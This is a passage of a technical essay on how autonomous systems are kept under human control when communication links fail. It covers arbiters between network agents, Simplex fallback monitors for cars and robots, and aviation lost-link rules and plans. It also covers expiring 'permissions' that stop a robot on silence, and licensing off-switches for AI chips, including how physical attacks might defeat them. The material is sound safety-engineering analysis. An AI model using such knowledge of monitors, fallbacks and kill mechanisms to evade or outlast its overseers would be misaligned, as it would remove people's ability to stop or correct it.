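*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) shows the effect with two automatic agents in a small O-RAN network with simulated radio. One agent reserves more capacity for a service that needs short delays. The other saves energy by reducing the total capacity whenever some of it is idle. The second agent treats the first agent's reserve as waste, and its cuts lengthen the delays that the first is meant to shorten. Neither has information about the other, and together they push the capacity up and down.

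The team's remedy is AURA, an arbiter between the agents and the network. It accepts a change only if the total stays feasible, the change is large enough to matter, and the same setting hasn't changed in the last 8 seconds. This minimum interval, called the dwell time, must be longer than the loop delay, which is the time between an action and the first decision based on its results. Otherwise an agent could change a setting again before observing the effect of its last change.

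Putting a change into effect took a median of 265 ms over 750 measurements. Adding the agents' five-second cycle and about a second for collecting measurements gives a loop delay of a little over 6 seconds, which Natanzi and Tang put at about 7. They chose a dwell time of 8 seconds, and their software will not start a test with a dwell time shorter than the estimated loop delay. By their own figures, the agents' five-second cycle accounts for most of the delay, although they describe enforcement as the bottleneck.

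They ran each arrangement five times, for six minutes each. The figures below are the share of measurements in which each service missed its target:

| Arrangement | Throughput service | Short-delay service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed shares, no agents | 0.6% | 82.8% |
| First agent only | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with AURA | 0.3% | 92.9% |

AURA protected the throughput service almost completely. It did not help the short-delay service, which performed badly throughout because the test network was noisy. Fixed shares with no agents (first row) did about as well, so on these two measures the arbiter mostly prevented the agents from doing harm.

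The dwell time also accounted for few rejections. Of the 548 changes that AURA rejected, 537 were infeasible and only 11 came too soon. Both agents followed simple hand-written rules, and the team plans to repeat the test with learned agents. The arbiter checks only the proposed change, so it should work the same way with them, but a learned agent might well propose changes at a different rate or in a different pattern.

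### Are fallbacks too cautious?

A fallback that stops the machine whenever there is any doubt would be safe but not very useful, so operators might loosen it or switch it off and lose that safety.

In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found this problem when they simulated a car whose learned driving system had failed to notice a stationary obstacle. (Sha, a co-author, helped to originate Simplex.) An earlier design, Perception Simplex, guards against such failures with a simple obstacle detector based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the fallback brings the car to a full stop.

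When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, and Perception Simplex stopped the car every time. After the obstacle was moved to the next lane, where it was harmless, the learned system completed all ten runs, but Perception Simplex completed only one. Its fallback had no information about lanes, so it braked for anything close.

Synergistic Simplex gives the fallback the lane markings that the learned system has detected. The fallback then brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. This raised the number of completed runs from one to seven out of ten, again without a collision. Completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone.

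Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that this reliance does no harm here as long as the lane detector works. If only the obstacle detector fails, the car is as safe as under the earlier design. If both fail at once, it is less safe, because the fallback may ignore an obstacle in the car's lane. The proof requires that neither detector depend on the other's output. In the simulated car, however, one neural network produces both outputs from the same cameras and lidar, so a single unusual scene could plausibly cause both to fail.

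The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and a speed below the limit set by the lidar's range, which excludes a lot of ordinary driving. Each design had only ten runs, though the difference between one and seven is large enough to take seriously.

Another way to reduce stops is to warn the learned system before overriding it. The fallback sends the planner the position of the missed obstacle and accepts any new plan that passes the check. In a different simulator, whose planner could use such warnings, the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. In the other 10, the planner did not start changing lanes early enough.

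Jäger and colleagues make the monitor less cautious by giving it more than one fallback to choose from. Each fallback can recover from some states that the others cannot, so the learned controller can run longer before the monitor has to step in. They use a slow fallback that can recover from more states and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. In idealised simulations with both available, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path when the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 m for the fast one. The gain is small, but using both adds almost no computing time.

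A neural network trained to imitate a human operator also drove the real robot around an urban test track in three runs. The fallbacks intervened about once per run, for about a second at most, not counting some needless interventions at the start and end of the track. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Three runs are too few to establish much about safety, but they suggest that a verified fallback can work without often interrupting a reasonably good policy.

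### When the model is wrong

Some of a fallback's caution is necessary. The proofs for the delivery robot use a simplified model of its motion that leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. In simulations with that model, the monitor had to predict only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot stayed within its 1 m limit in all 4,000 runs, despite deliberately faulty steering commands.

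The real robot did not. Jäger and colleagues drove it around circles of three sizes, using the slow fallback, the fast one or both, and again gave it faulty commands. The table shows the range over these nine combinations.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted (s) | Largest distance from the path (m) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5.4 to 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

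Only the longest prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every combination. With a 0.5-second prediction, each fallback was safe on its own, but the robot exceeded the limit three times when the monitor could choose between them. Allowing that choice made the design less cautious but also reduced its safety margin.

"Verified" here means verified for a particular model of the machine. The proof was correct, but the robot did not move exactly as the model predicted, and the team found the right margin by testing. Zheng and colleagues allow for this mismatch in their proposed Simplex layer for machines that use large AI models. Formal verification supplies the limits that the monitor enforces, and test results help set the thresholds at which it switches. Their design also keeps the large models from controlling the machine directly.

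This margin also shortens the deadline. If the robot at the door needed to switch 0.75 seconds early, the overseer would have only half of the robot's 1.5 seconds to reply.

Even so, testing a fallback takes much less work than testing a learned policy. The delivery robot's fallback follows a short geometric rule, and when a test fails, an engineer can identify and correct the fault, such as a failure to account for wheel slip. Engineers can also leave the fallback unchanged when they retrain the policy, so the evidence from its earlier tests still holds.

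### What the fallback protects

A fallback prevents only the states that its designers have marked as unsafe. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose route planner issued faulty commands. Without coming near a collision, a car could skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take so long that it could no longer finish within its fuel budget.

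Each method had 108 runs. With no protection, the car completed its mission 44% of the time. Adding a Simplex fallback that guarded against collisions and similar dangers left the figure at 44%, and the car still entered a restricted area in 31% of runs. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could complete its mission raised the success rate to 73% and cut restricted-area violations to 15%.

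Predicting ahead was essential. Another monitor, which checked the mission rules only against the car's current state, detected a problem in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44% because the car had often gone too far to recover. The idea of a recoverable set therefore applies to tasks as well as to safety. For example, no controller can complete the mission if the car has too little fuel left to reach its last checkpoint, even though the car is in no danger.

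These results suggest that remote overseers can send many instructions before they are needed, so that a stalled link doesn't block them. To keep a robot out of a loading bay, an overseer can add the bay to the monitor's unsafe states in advance. The monitor will then enforce the rule through any stall, whatever the learned policy proposes. The same goes for a speed limit near people or a minimum battery level. However, engineers must express each rule in terms of things the machine can measure, which is easy for a loading bay and much harder for "don't get in the way of the paramedics".

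The overseer still has to send unforeseen orders over the link. If the overseer decides that the robot should stop because it is carrying the wrong medicine, the robot may be in a recoverable state, in which case the monitor would not intervene.

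## The aviation view: bound the delay on board, and carry on with an agreed plan when the link is lost

A verified fallback can keep an aircraft from hitting something, but an aircraft that has lost its link also has to land somewhere. Aviation engineers design the onboard network so that they can calculate its longest possible delay. The external link has no such limit, so they set a deadline for it and agree in advance what the aircraft will do when that deadline passes.

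### A worst case for every message on board

On older airliners, each computer sends its data over its own wires. The Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 replace much of this wiring with a shared network, in which switches forward packets of data called frames. Airbus calls the design AFDX (Avionics Full-Duplex Switched Ethernet), and the industry standard is ARINC 664 Part 7.

An ordinary office network has no upper limit on delay. Any computer on it can send any amount of data, and the other computers' frames then wait in a queue until the switch runs out of memory and discards some. In AFDX, engineers instead give each flow of messages a fixed route, a minimum gap between frames (from 1 to 128 ms) and a maximum frame size (at most 1,518 bytes). The first switch on the route discards frames that break these limits, so a faulty computer can't crowd out the others. Each frame normally travels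 over two separate networks, and the receiver keeps whichever copy arrives first.

With these limits, engineers can use network calculus, a branch of mathematics that describes queues by their upper limits instead of their averages. Suppose that at most b + rt bits arrive at a switch's output port in any period of t seconds, so b is the largest burst and r is the long-run rate. After a delay of at most T seconds, the port sends at least R bits per second. (T here is a property of the switch, not a deadline.) If r is no greater than R, then

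delay ≤ T + b/R

The worst case is a full burst arriving all at once. The port may take T seconds to start sending and then needs b/R seconds to clear the burst. A bit that arrives t seconds after the burst waits at most

T + b/R − t(1 − r/R)

which is no longer, because the port clears the queue at least as fast as new traffic adds to it.

As an example, take a port that sends 100 Mbit/s and serves 50 flows. Each flow may send one frame of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, every 8 ms. If all 50 send at the same instant, b is 400,000 bits. The long-run rate r is 50 Mbit/s, safely below R. Allowing 0.1 ms for the switch itself, the longest delay is

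0.1 ms + 400,000 / 100,000,000 s = 4.1 ms

A frame needs only about 0.18 ms when the port is idle, so the bound is more than 20 times the delay on a quiet network. The real bound is slightly higher, at 4.35 ms, because a sender may release a frame up to 0.5 ms late. This can bring the frame closer to the next one, which raises b by about 6%. On a route through several switches, engineers repeat the calculation at each switch, with a larger burst each time because queues bunch frames together.

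This leaves much of the network's capacity idle, but messages between a timer, a monitor and an autopilot are guaranteed to arrive within a few milliseconds. The calculation works because one manufacturer knows every sender on the aircraft in advance, whereas nobody knows every sender on a public radio link. During an outage the port sends nothing, so the formula adds the full length of the outage to T, and nobody can put a limit on that length.

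### When a link counts as lost

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, has written rules for the link between a remote pilot and a large unmanned aircraft. They form Volume VI of Annex 10 to the international aviation treaty, and ICAO's *Introduction to the First Version of Annex 10, Volume VI* (2023) reprints the full text. At any moment, the aircraft and its pilot station are in one of these states:

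| State | Condition of the link | What ends the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | Good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time | An interruption |
| Lost-link decision state | Interrupted, but for no longer than the decision time | The link recovers, or the decision time runs out |
| Lost link | Interrupted for longer than the decision time | An action by the remote pilot, once the link is back |

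The lost-link decision time is a deadline in the sense used so far. However, the definition of an interruption covers not only silence but also a link that is intermittent, delays messages too much or corrupts them.

Excessive delay is easy to miss. Suppose the pilot station sends a heartbeat every second and the link delays each one by ten seconds. After the first ten seconds, the heartbeats still arrive once a second, so a timer that waits for the next one will never expire. The aircraft can detect the delay only if each message carries the time it was sent. ICAO requires timestamps on the link, in Coordinated Universal Time, although it prescribes them to keep messages in sequence and sets no maximum age.

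Either the system or the pilot can declare the link lost. A link can also fail in only one direction, so that the aircraft still receives commands but the pilot can no longer see what it is doing. ICAO therefore requires automatic monitoring on the aircraft and at the pilot station. The monitoring system must alert the pilot if either end stops sending or receiving, or if the monitoring system itself fails.

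The lost-link state is deliberately harder to leave than to enter. The timer can put the aircraft into it automatically, but only the pilot can take it out. Phan and colleagues' rover, by contrast, returned control to its learned controller automatically once it was well clear of obstacles. An intermittent radio link gives no comparable sign that it is safe to switch back, and an aircraft that alternated between its pilot's commands and its contingency plan would be very hard for others to predict.

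### How long to wait

ICAO requires the decision time to fit "the operational management and safety requirements of the airspace" but gives no number, so the same aircraft may need a different deadline on each part of its route.

Near a busy airport, controllers commonly keep aircraft at the same height 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 200 knots each close that gap in 27 seconds, so a 30-second decision time would be too long if the controller were relying on the remote pilot to turn one of them. Over an ocean, where the separation might be 30 nautical miles, the same two aircraft would take four and a half minutes to close the gap.

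The ordinary delay of a working link also uses up some of this margin. According to *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026), ICAO has begun to check whether current separation distances leave room for link delay. It had not published the results by April 2026, but Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers' associations on the ICAO panel for remotely piloted aircraft, thinks controllers may well have to keep these aircraft farther from others, especially near airports. That would conflict with the panel's long-held assumption that controllers could treat a remotely piloted aircraft like any other.

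ICAO has agreed to develop initial performance figures for particular situations, especially over the high seas. Until it publishes them, each operator has to justify a decision time to its own regulator.

### What the aircraft does next

Where an O-RAN node can only continue or halt, an aircraft follows a plan with several stages. It may continue on its route, loiter (circle at a chosen place), return to where it took off, or land somewhere else. For a large survey drone, the plan might be:

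1. Stay on the last cleared route and height for five minutes.
2. Fly to a loiter point away from other traffic and circle there for half an hour, in case the link returns.
3. Fly to a prearranged landing site by a fixed route and land automatically.

The first stage gives controllers time to notice the lost link and move other aircraft. The second gives the pilot time to fix the link, since doing so is often better than landing at once. The third has to start while the aircraft is still in the recoverable set and has enough fuel to reach the landing site.

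Air traffic controllers need the plan beforehand because they may be unable to get it once the link fails. A remote pilot often talks to them through the aircraft's own radio, and the command link carries the voice between pilot and aircraft. If the link fails, the pilot may lose the radio too and have to telephone. In the United States, the aircraft can signal a lost link by setting its transponder, which answers radar with a four-digit code, to 7400. Controllers can tell from the code that the aircraft is following a plan, but not which one.

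The plan doesn't determine everything the aircraft does after the link is lost, because its detect-and-avoid system, which spots other traffic and steers around it, stays active. Diotalevi points out that the aircraft may automatically manoeuvre away from fighters sent to intercept it, and that their pilots could mistake this for an attempt to escape. New ICAO provisions would warn interceptors about this and add a standard radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK" (C2 means command and control).

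### Which rules apply now

ICAO adopted Volume VI in March 2021 and set it to apply from 26 November 2026. That date has passed, but later decisions have made the volume's status hard to establish.

Diotalevi (2024) wrote that ICAO had postponed its standards for remotely piloted aircraft to November 2028, but noted that only partial information was available. However, the companion rules for operators, Annex 6 Part IV, still contained the 2026 date when they became effective in July 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO issues annex on safe and standardised RPAS operations*. ICAO's technical commission has since recommended postponing those rules until November 2030.

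The proposed delay seems to cover only the operators' rules. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) lists a postponement of Annex 6 Part IV among the decisions due that spring, but no change to Volume VI. National versions of Volume VI also kept the original date of 26 November 2026. Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Regulations Part 10F* (2024) is due to come into force that day, and Fiji's version, CAAF's *SD ATELCOM VOL VI Edition 1.1 IC* (2025), is due to become applicable the same day.

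Volume VI is probably now formally in force, but the rules for the operators who would use it may not apply until 2030. It is also incomplete. The first edition leaves the chapters on particular satellite and ground radio systems "to be developed", and Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* reports that ICAO was still finalising provisions on the link in spring 2026. A country can also notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

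Small drones in the United States come under a separate set of rules, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly farther, as Badgi (2026) explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. Around the time the government proposed a replacement, only about 240 operators had such permission, according to a company quoted in FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

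The replacement, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, mostly below 400 feet (about 120 m). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed it in August 2025, and Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December. US operators therefore still needed waivers at that point.

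The proposal would require operators to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for a lost link, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. A pilot can give way only to a drone whose path is reasonably predictable, so a drone's behaviour after a lost link matters to people who have no connection with its operator.

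### Why not stop?

The best argument for continuing is that aircraft can't stay stopped in the air. An aeroplane stays up only while it moves, and a hovering drone will exhaust its battery, usually within an hour. Stopping therefore means coming down wherever the link happened to fail, which could be on a school or a motorway. A landing site chosen before take-off is almost always better.

The second reason is the safety of other aircraft nearby. A controller can keep them clear of an aircraft that nobody can command, provided that its path is known. If the aircraft improvises, it may well pick a better route for itself, but the controller then has to clear a much larger area around it. It is therefore often safer for everyone if the aircraft follows the plan the controller has, even if that plan is mediocre.

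Crewed aviation has relied on this reasoning for decades. Under US rules, a pilot whose radio fails in cloud must continue on the route the controller last assigned. If there is none, the pilot flies the route the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan. The rules set the altitude in a similar way, so the pilot and controller can both work out what the aircraft will do without talking.

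That precedent is weaker for remotely piloted aircraft, though. The pilot of a crewed aircraft with a dead radio can still look out of the window and abandon the plan in an emergency, and US rules require a pilot who reaches clear weather to stay in it and land as soon as practicable. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link has only the decision-making ability its designers built into it.

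Stopping also gives power to anyone who can block the link. If an aircraft lands whenever it loses its link, a person with a cheap jammer can choose where it lands. Continuing with a plan removes most of that power, but it also lets the aircraft keep flying when the cause of the lost link is a reason to stop.

### How often the plan would run

No regulator has yet published a link-reliability figure that all these aircraft must meet. The proposed Part 108 would require "adequate communications coverage" but does not define it, an omission that Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes. The commentary suggests availability above 99% and a delay of at most 250 ms.

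Availability, like the percentage of commands that arrive on time, doesn't show how long each gap lasts, so we can't tell from it how often an aircraft will use its contingency plan. The ICAO task force on link performance has also considered latency, corruption and continuity, which is the chance that a link working at the start of an exchange will keep working until the end.

The Starlink outages that Fang and colleagues recorded allow a rough estimate. Suppose an aircraft had the same connection, and outages were spread evenly over time:

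| Decision time | Lost links per flight hour | Lost links per 8-hour flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 5 seconds | 0.046 | 0.37 |

With the five-second deadline, about 31% of 8-hour flights would include at least one declared lost link. Extending the deadline to eight seconds would remove almost four fifths of the declarations. However, the terminal was on the ground, and an aircraft could have a worse connection when banking points its antenna away from the satellites.

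Sending everything over two networks would probably help, as it did for the car in Denmark, but that result was measured in packets and can't simply be converted into a number of lost links for an aircraft.

For large airliners, regulators expect any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Ordinary radio links fail far more often than that. At 0.046 lost links an hour, an aircraft would meet the airliner standard only if no more than one in every 46 million lost links led to disaster. Smaller unmanned aircraft face looser targets, but their designers still have to treat a lost link as a normal event and get most of the safety from the plan and the equipment that flies it.

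### When the plan is out of date

An agreed plan reflects what people knew when they agreed to it. Since then, a storm may have moved over the loiter point, or another aircraft may have blocked the runway. The pilot may know this but be unable to send a new plan.

Pilots can reduce the problem by updating the plan throughout the flight, while the link still works. If the last update was u minutes before the link failed, and the aircraft reaches some part of the plan s minutes after the failure, the information behind that part is

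u + s

minutes old. Updates reduce only u. For a drone 20 minutes from its landing site, updates every 10 minutes keep the plan less than 30 minutes old on arrival. For an aircraft four hours out over an ocean, the plan will be at least four hours old on arrival, however often the pilot updates it. The objection is therefore weak for short flights and strong for long ones.

Part of the answer is to separate what changes quickly from what changes slowly. Detect-and-avoid handles other traffic as it appears, without relying on the plan. Terrain and runway positions hardly change during a flight. Weather and runway closures fall in between, and a plan can allow for them with alternatives, such as a second landing site if the aircraft measures too much wind at the first. Each alternative makes the aircraft a little harder to predict, so controllers need to know the conditions for switching as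 well as the routes.

The aircraft could also make a new plan when the emergency begins. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, does this for small crewed aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, runway length and remaining fuel, then flies there and lands. It also announces over the radio what it is doing, which restores some of the predictability. A drone could do the same if its own radio still worked, although a controller might have only a few minutes to clear the way.

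The aircraft will fly into any new hazard that neither the plan nor the sensors cover. Advocates of continuing have to accept that risk, and argue that it is smaller than the risk of coming down at random.

### Software that flies the plan

In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its plan for a lost link was to return to base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the helicopter from following the plan.

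Certification is meant to make such faults very rare. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C for airborne software. Engineers first work out the worst consequence of a failure, which determines how strict the process must be. The strictest level, A, has 71 objectives. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and must account for any code not linked to a requirement. They must also show that tests have exercised every decision in the code, including each condition that can change its outcome.

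The process assumes that someone can write down beforehand what the software should do. That is fairly easy for a contingency plan. An engineer can trace and test a requirement such as "if the link has been interrupted for 30 seconds, fly to point A at 3,000 feet".

A learned policy fits this process badly, because its individual parameter values cannot be traced to requirements. A developer could also report complete code coverage after learning almost nothing about how the policy behaves, because a neural network's program consists largely of a few multiply and add instructions, repeated many times, and a single input can exercise nearly all of them.

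Formal verification can fill part of the gap when the network is small. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons. The team proved several properties for every input in a given range, and found one network that violated a required property. A network that interprets camera images has many thousands of inputs, so the method is hard to extend to it.

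Regulators have started to write separate guidance for learned components. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data cover them, test the model on data it has not seen, and monitor it in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that engineers freeze before use from models that keep learning in flight. A frozen model at least stays the same as the one the engineers tested. The FAA favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

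EASA also sorts applications by how much a person remains in charge. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works with one, and at level 3 it acts largely by itself. The 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels. An aircraft might fit level 2 while its remote pilot can correct the learned policy. But if the policy keeps flying after the link is lost, nobody can override it, so the aircraft has in effect moved to level 3 and the guidance no longer covers it.

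The obvious way to avoid this is to give the contingency plan to a conventional autopilot and let the learned policy fly only while the link works. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an arrangement much like Simplex. The expiry of the lost-link timer would also trigger the switch to the autopilot.

This arrangement also helps when an order to stop is lost. Suppose the pilot thinks the learned policy is behaving strangely and orders it off just as the link fails. The order never arrives, but when the decision time runs out, the conventional autopilot takes over from the policy anyway and keeps the aircraft flying.

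## The case for stopping on silence: permission that expires

If a hospital robot is carrying the wrong medicine and the link fails just before an overseer orders it to stop, a verified fallback controller won't intervene, and a contingency plan like an aircraft's might well have the robot finish the delivery.

Advocates of stopping on silence would let the robot move only while the overseer keeps renewing an expiring permission. The overseer stops the robot by no longer renewing the permission, which works even when the link is broken because it doesn't require sending a message.

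Computer scientists call a permission that expires a lease. Gray and Cheriton introduced it in *Leases* (1989) so that a file server could take back a computer's right to a stored copy of a file, even if that computer had crashed or lost contact.

### How the permission works

The robot carries a small timing circuit, separate from the learned policy, that controls power to the motors. The overseer has a secret key for making digital signatures, which the circuit can check but can't forge. They repeat the first three steps below every P seconds:

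1. The circuit picks a random number, notes the time on its own clock and sends the number to the overseer.
2. If the overseer is content for the robot to continue, it signs a permission containing that number and a length L, and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and the number, then sets the expiry time to L seconds after the time it noted in step 1.
4. If the clock reaches the expiry time before a new permission arrives, the circuit cuts power to the motors and the brakes come on.

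P is shorter than L, so on a working link each new permission arrives before the previous one expires. The random number, known as a nonce, prevents anyone from reusing a recorded permission.

Radio-controlled locomotives, which brake when they lose the radio signal, already do something similar without signatures.

### The latest the robot can stop

Let t be the moment when the overseer issues the last permission. The circuit counts L seconds from its request, which it sent before t, so with a perfect clock the permission expires no later than t + L. A slow clock could add an error ε, and the robot then needs a time S to come to rest. It has therefore stopped by

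t + L + ε + S

This bound does not depend on the link's delay. An ordinary stop order takes effect after D + S seconds, where D is that delay and has no upper limit. The overseer can still send a stop order, which on a working link will usually arrive long before the permission expires, so the expiry matters only in the worst case.

For a robot moving at 2 m/s with brakes that slow it at 1 m/s², S is 2 seconds. If L is 10 seconds and the clock is accurate to 100 parts per million, ε is a thousandth of a second. The robot stops within about 12 seconds of the last renewal and travels at most 22 m.

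The bound depends on when the circuit starts counting. If it started when a permission arrived, the bound would again depend on the link's delay. A permission that spent 31 seconds in a queue could restart a robot whose overseer had since decided to keep it stopped. The overseer could instead write a time of day on each permission, but then the two clocks would have to agree, and anyone able to set the robot's clock back could extend the robot's authority. Counting from the request only requires the circuit's clock to run at roughly the right speed.

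Two constraints determine L. If the robot must stop within d metres of where it was at the last renewal, and it moves at speed v and brakes at rate a, then

L ≤ d/v − v/2a − ε

which is almost the same as the formula for the longest safe wait at a door. If the wrong medicine is 40 m from the patient, the robot at 2 m/s can have a permission of up to 19 seconds. The other constraint comes from the link. To survive an outage of g seconds, a permission needs

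L ≥ P + g

plus a little for the round trip, because the last renewal may already be P seconds old when the outage begins. (This assumes the circuit asks again as soon as the link returns.) If the link's ordinary outages are too long for both conditions to hold, no value of L will work, and the designer has to slow the robot down, improve the link or accept some needless stops.

### Needless stops and late stops

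A machine with a short permission can lose a lot of working time to brief outages. In the simulated border network, outages begin at a rate of 0.01 per second, or 36 an hour, and each lasts 5 seconds. A 2-second permission lapses in every one, causing about 36 needless stops an hour. If the machine takes 30 seconds to restart each time, it is idle for about 20 minutes of every hour.

A 10-second permission would cause almost no needless stops, because only overlapping outages could outlast it. But the machine could run for about 10 seconds after losing contact, and would then need time to brake. If the machine renews its permission every second, anything much over 6 seconds would be enough for this link. In the study's stress tests, however, outages lasted 10 seconds, so a 10-second permission would lapse in every one.

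Outages on a real link vary in length. These estimates use the Starlink outages that Fang and colleagues recorded, for a robot that moves at 2 m/s and renews every second:

| Permission length (s) | Needless stops per day, at most | Farthest travel after the last renewal (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 5 | 8 |
| 6 | about 1 | 14 |
| 33 | none in three months | 68 |

Drones on commercial 5G networks would also have trouble with a 2-second permission. *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) analyses 547 recordings from four operators' networks and finds that 16.9% of handovers in the air left the drone without data for at least a second, even though the network logged them as successful. The median gap was about 2.2 seconds, so more than half of these gaps would outlast a 2-second permission. At least one handover in twelve would therefore stop the drone.

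How much safety the needless stops add depends on how often an outage delays an urgent order. Suppose an overseer has to stop a machine urgently once a month, and the link is down 5% of the time, as in the border simulation. An outage then delays one urgent order every 20 months on average. Over those 20 months, a machine that runs day and night with a 2-second permission would stop needlessly about half a million times. The delayed order would still have arrived within 5 seconds, when the outage ended.

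On these figures, a permission shorter than the ordinary outages does far more harm than good. An expiring permission is useful when an outage has no known end, because someone has cut a cable or jammed the radio, or because the overseer's building is on fire. L should therefore be a little longer than the link's routine outages. The estimate assumes that outages and emergencies are unrelated, which was not true of the San Francisco power cut. The more often they coincide, the stronger the case for a short permission.

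Designers can also make a needless stop less disruptive. Unlike a stop order, an expiry is predictable, because the circuit always tracks the time remaining. A local controller can use that time to slow the robot gradually as the permission runs out, or to keep it out of a narrow corridor unless it has enough time to get through. Whether a particular machine can stop safely at all is a separate problem.

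### Licences for AI chips

The most detailed proposals for expiring permission concern the chips that train and run large AI models. A government may allow a company to buy such chips but worry that someone will steal them or resell them abroad. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that each unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

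*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes delivering a basic version as an update to firmware, the software built into a chip. Existing chips could support it within a year if they can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and store data securely with the power off. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three features. A physical attack could defeat the scheme, but it might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

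A later design, which Petrie (2025) sets out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts the check into the circuitry itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as routing data. A block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
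3. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that nonce, and the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

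Petrie chose a design that stops on silence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. The hospital robot's overseer has the same problem for a few seconds at a time.

The allowance counts operations instead of seconds, so the block needs no clock, but it doesn't limit how long the chip can run. An allowance that lasts one day at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of the speed, and an idle chip keeps its allowance for as long as it has power. Counting operations is reasonable when the danger is a huge training run, but a moving robot needs a limit in seconds.

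These licences would also last much longer than a robot's permission. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that if the network failed there would be time to send new ones by satellite or carry them in on a storage device. A chip in a data centre is safe once it is switched off. But if a robot's learned policy ran on such a chip, the robot would lose its controller when the licence expired, possibly while moving, so something else would have to apply the brakes.

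Both of Petrie's schemes exist only as designs, and Petrie reports no prototype of the security block. New chips usually take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the ones already in use takes longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. It presents firmware measures of this kind as a way to reduce smuggling, not as perfect security.

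### What existing rules require

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Since 2012, the US military has required designers of such weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapon does not select and attack new targets by itself if communications are degraded or lost. The rule appeared in the first edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the current edition (2023) keeps it. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the current edition also still lists degraded communications among the causes of failure.

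This default restricts one function and leaves the rest of the machine running. The drone can keep flying, and the weapon can still attack a target that an operator selected before the link failed. The permission to attack that target doesn't expire when the link goes silent. If the operator later realises that the target is a school bus, an order to call off the attack won't reach the weapon, and the attack can still go ahead. A separate rule in the directive comes closer to making permission expire, by requiring an autonomous weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area to break it off or get further input from its operator.

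These rules may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that a rapid revision could put service members and allies at risk and asking what the department would do if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new edition.

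Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a civilian system classed as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

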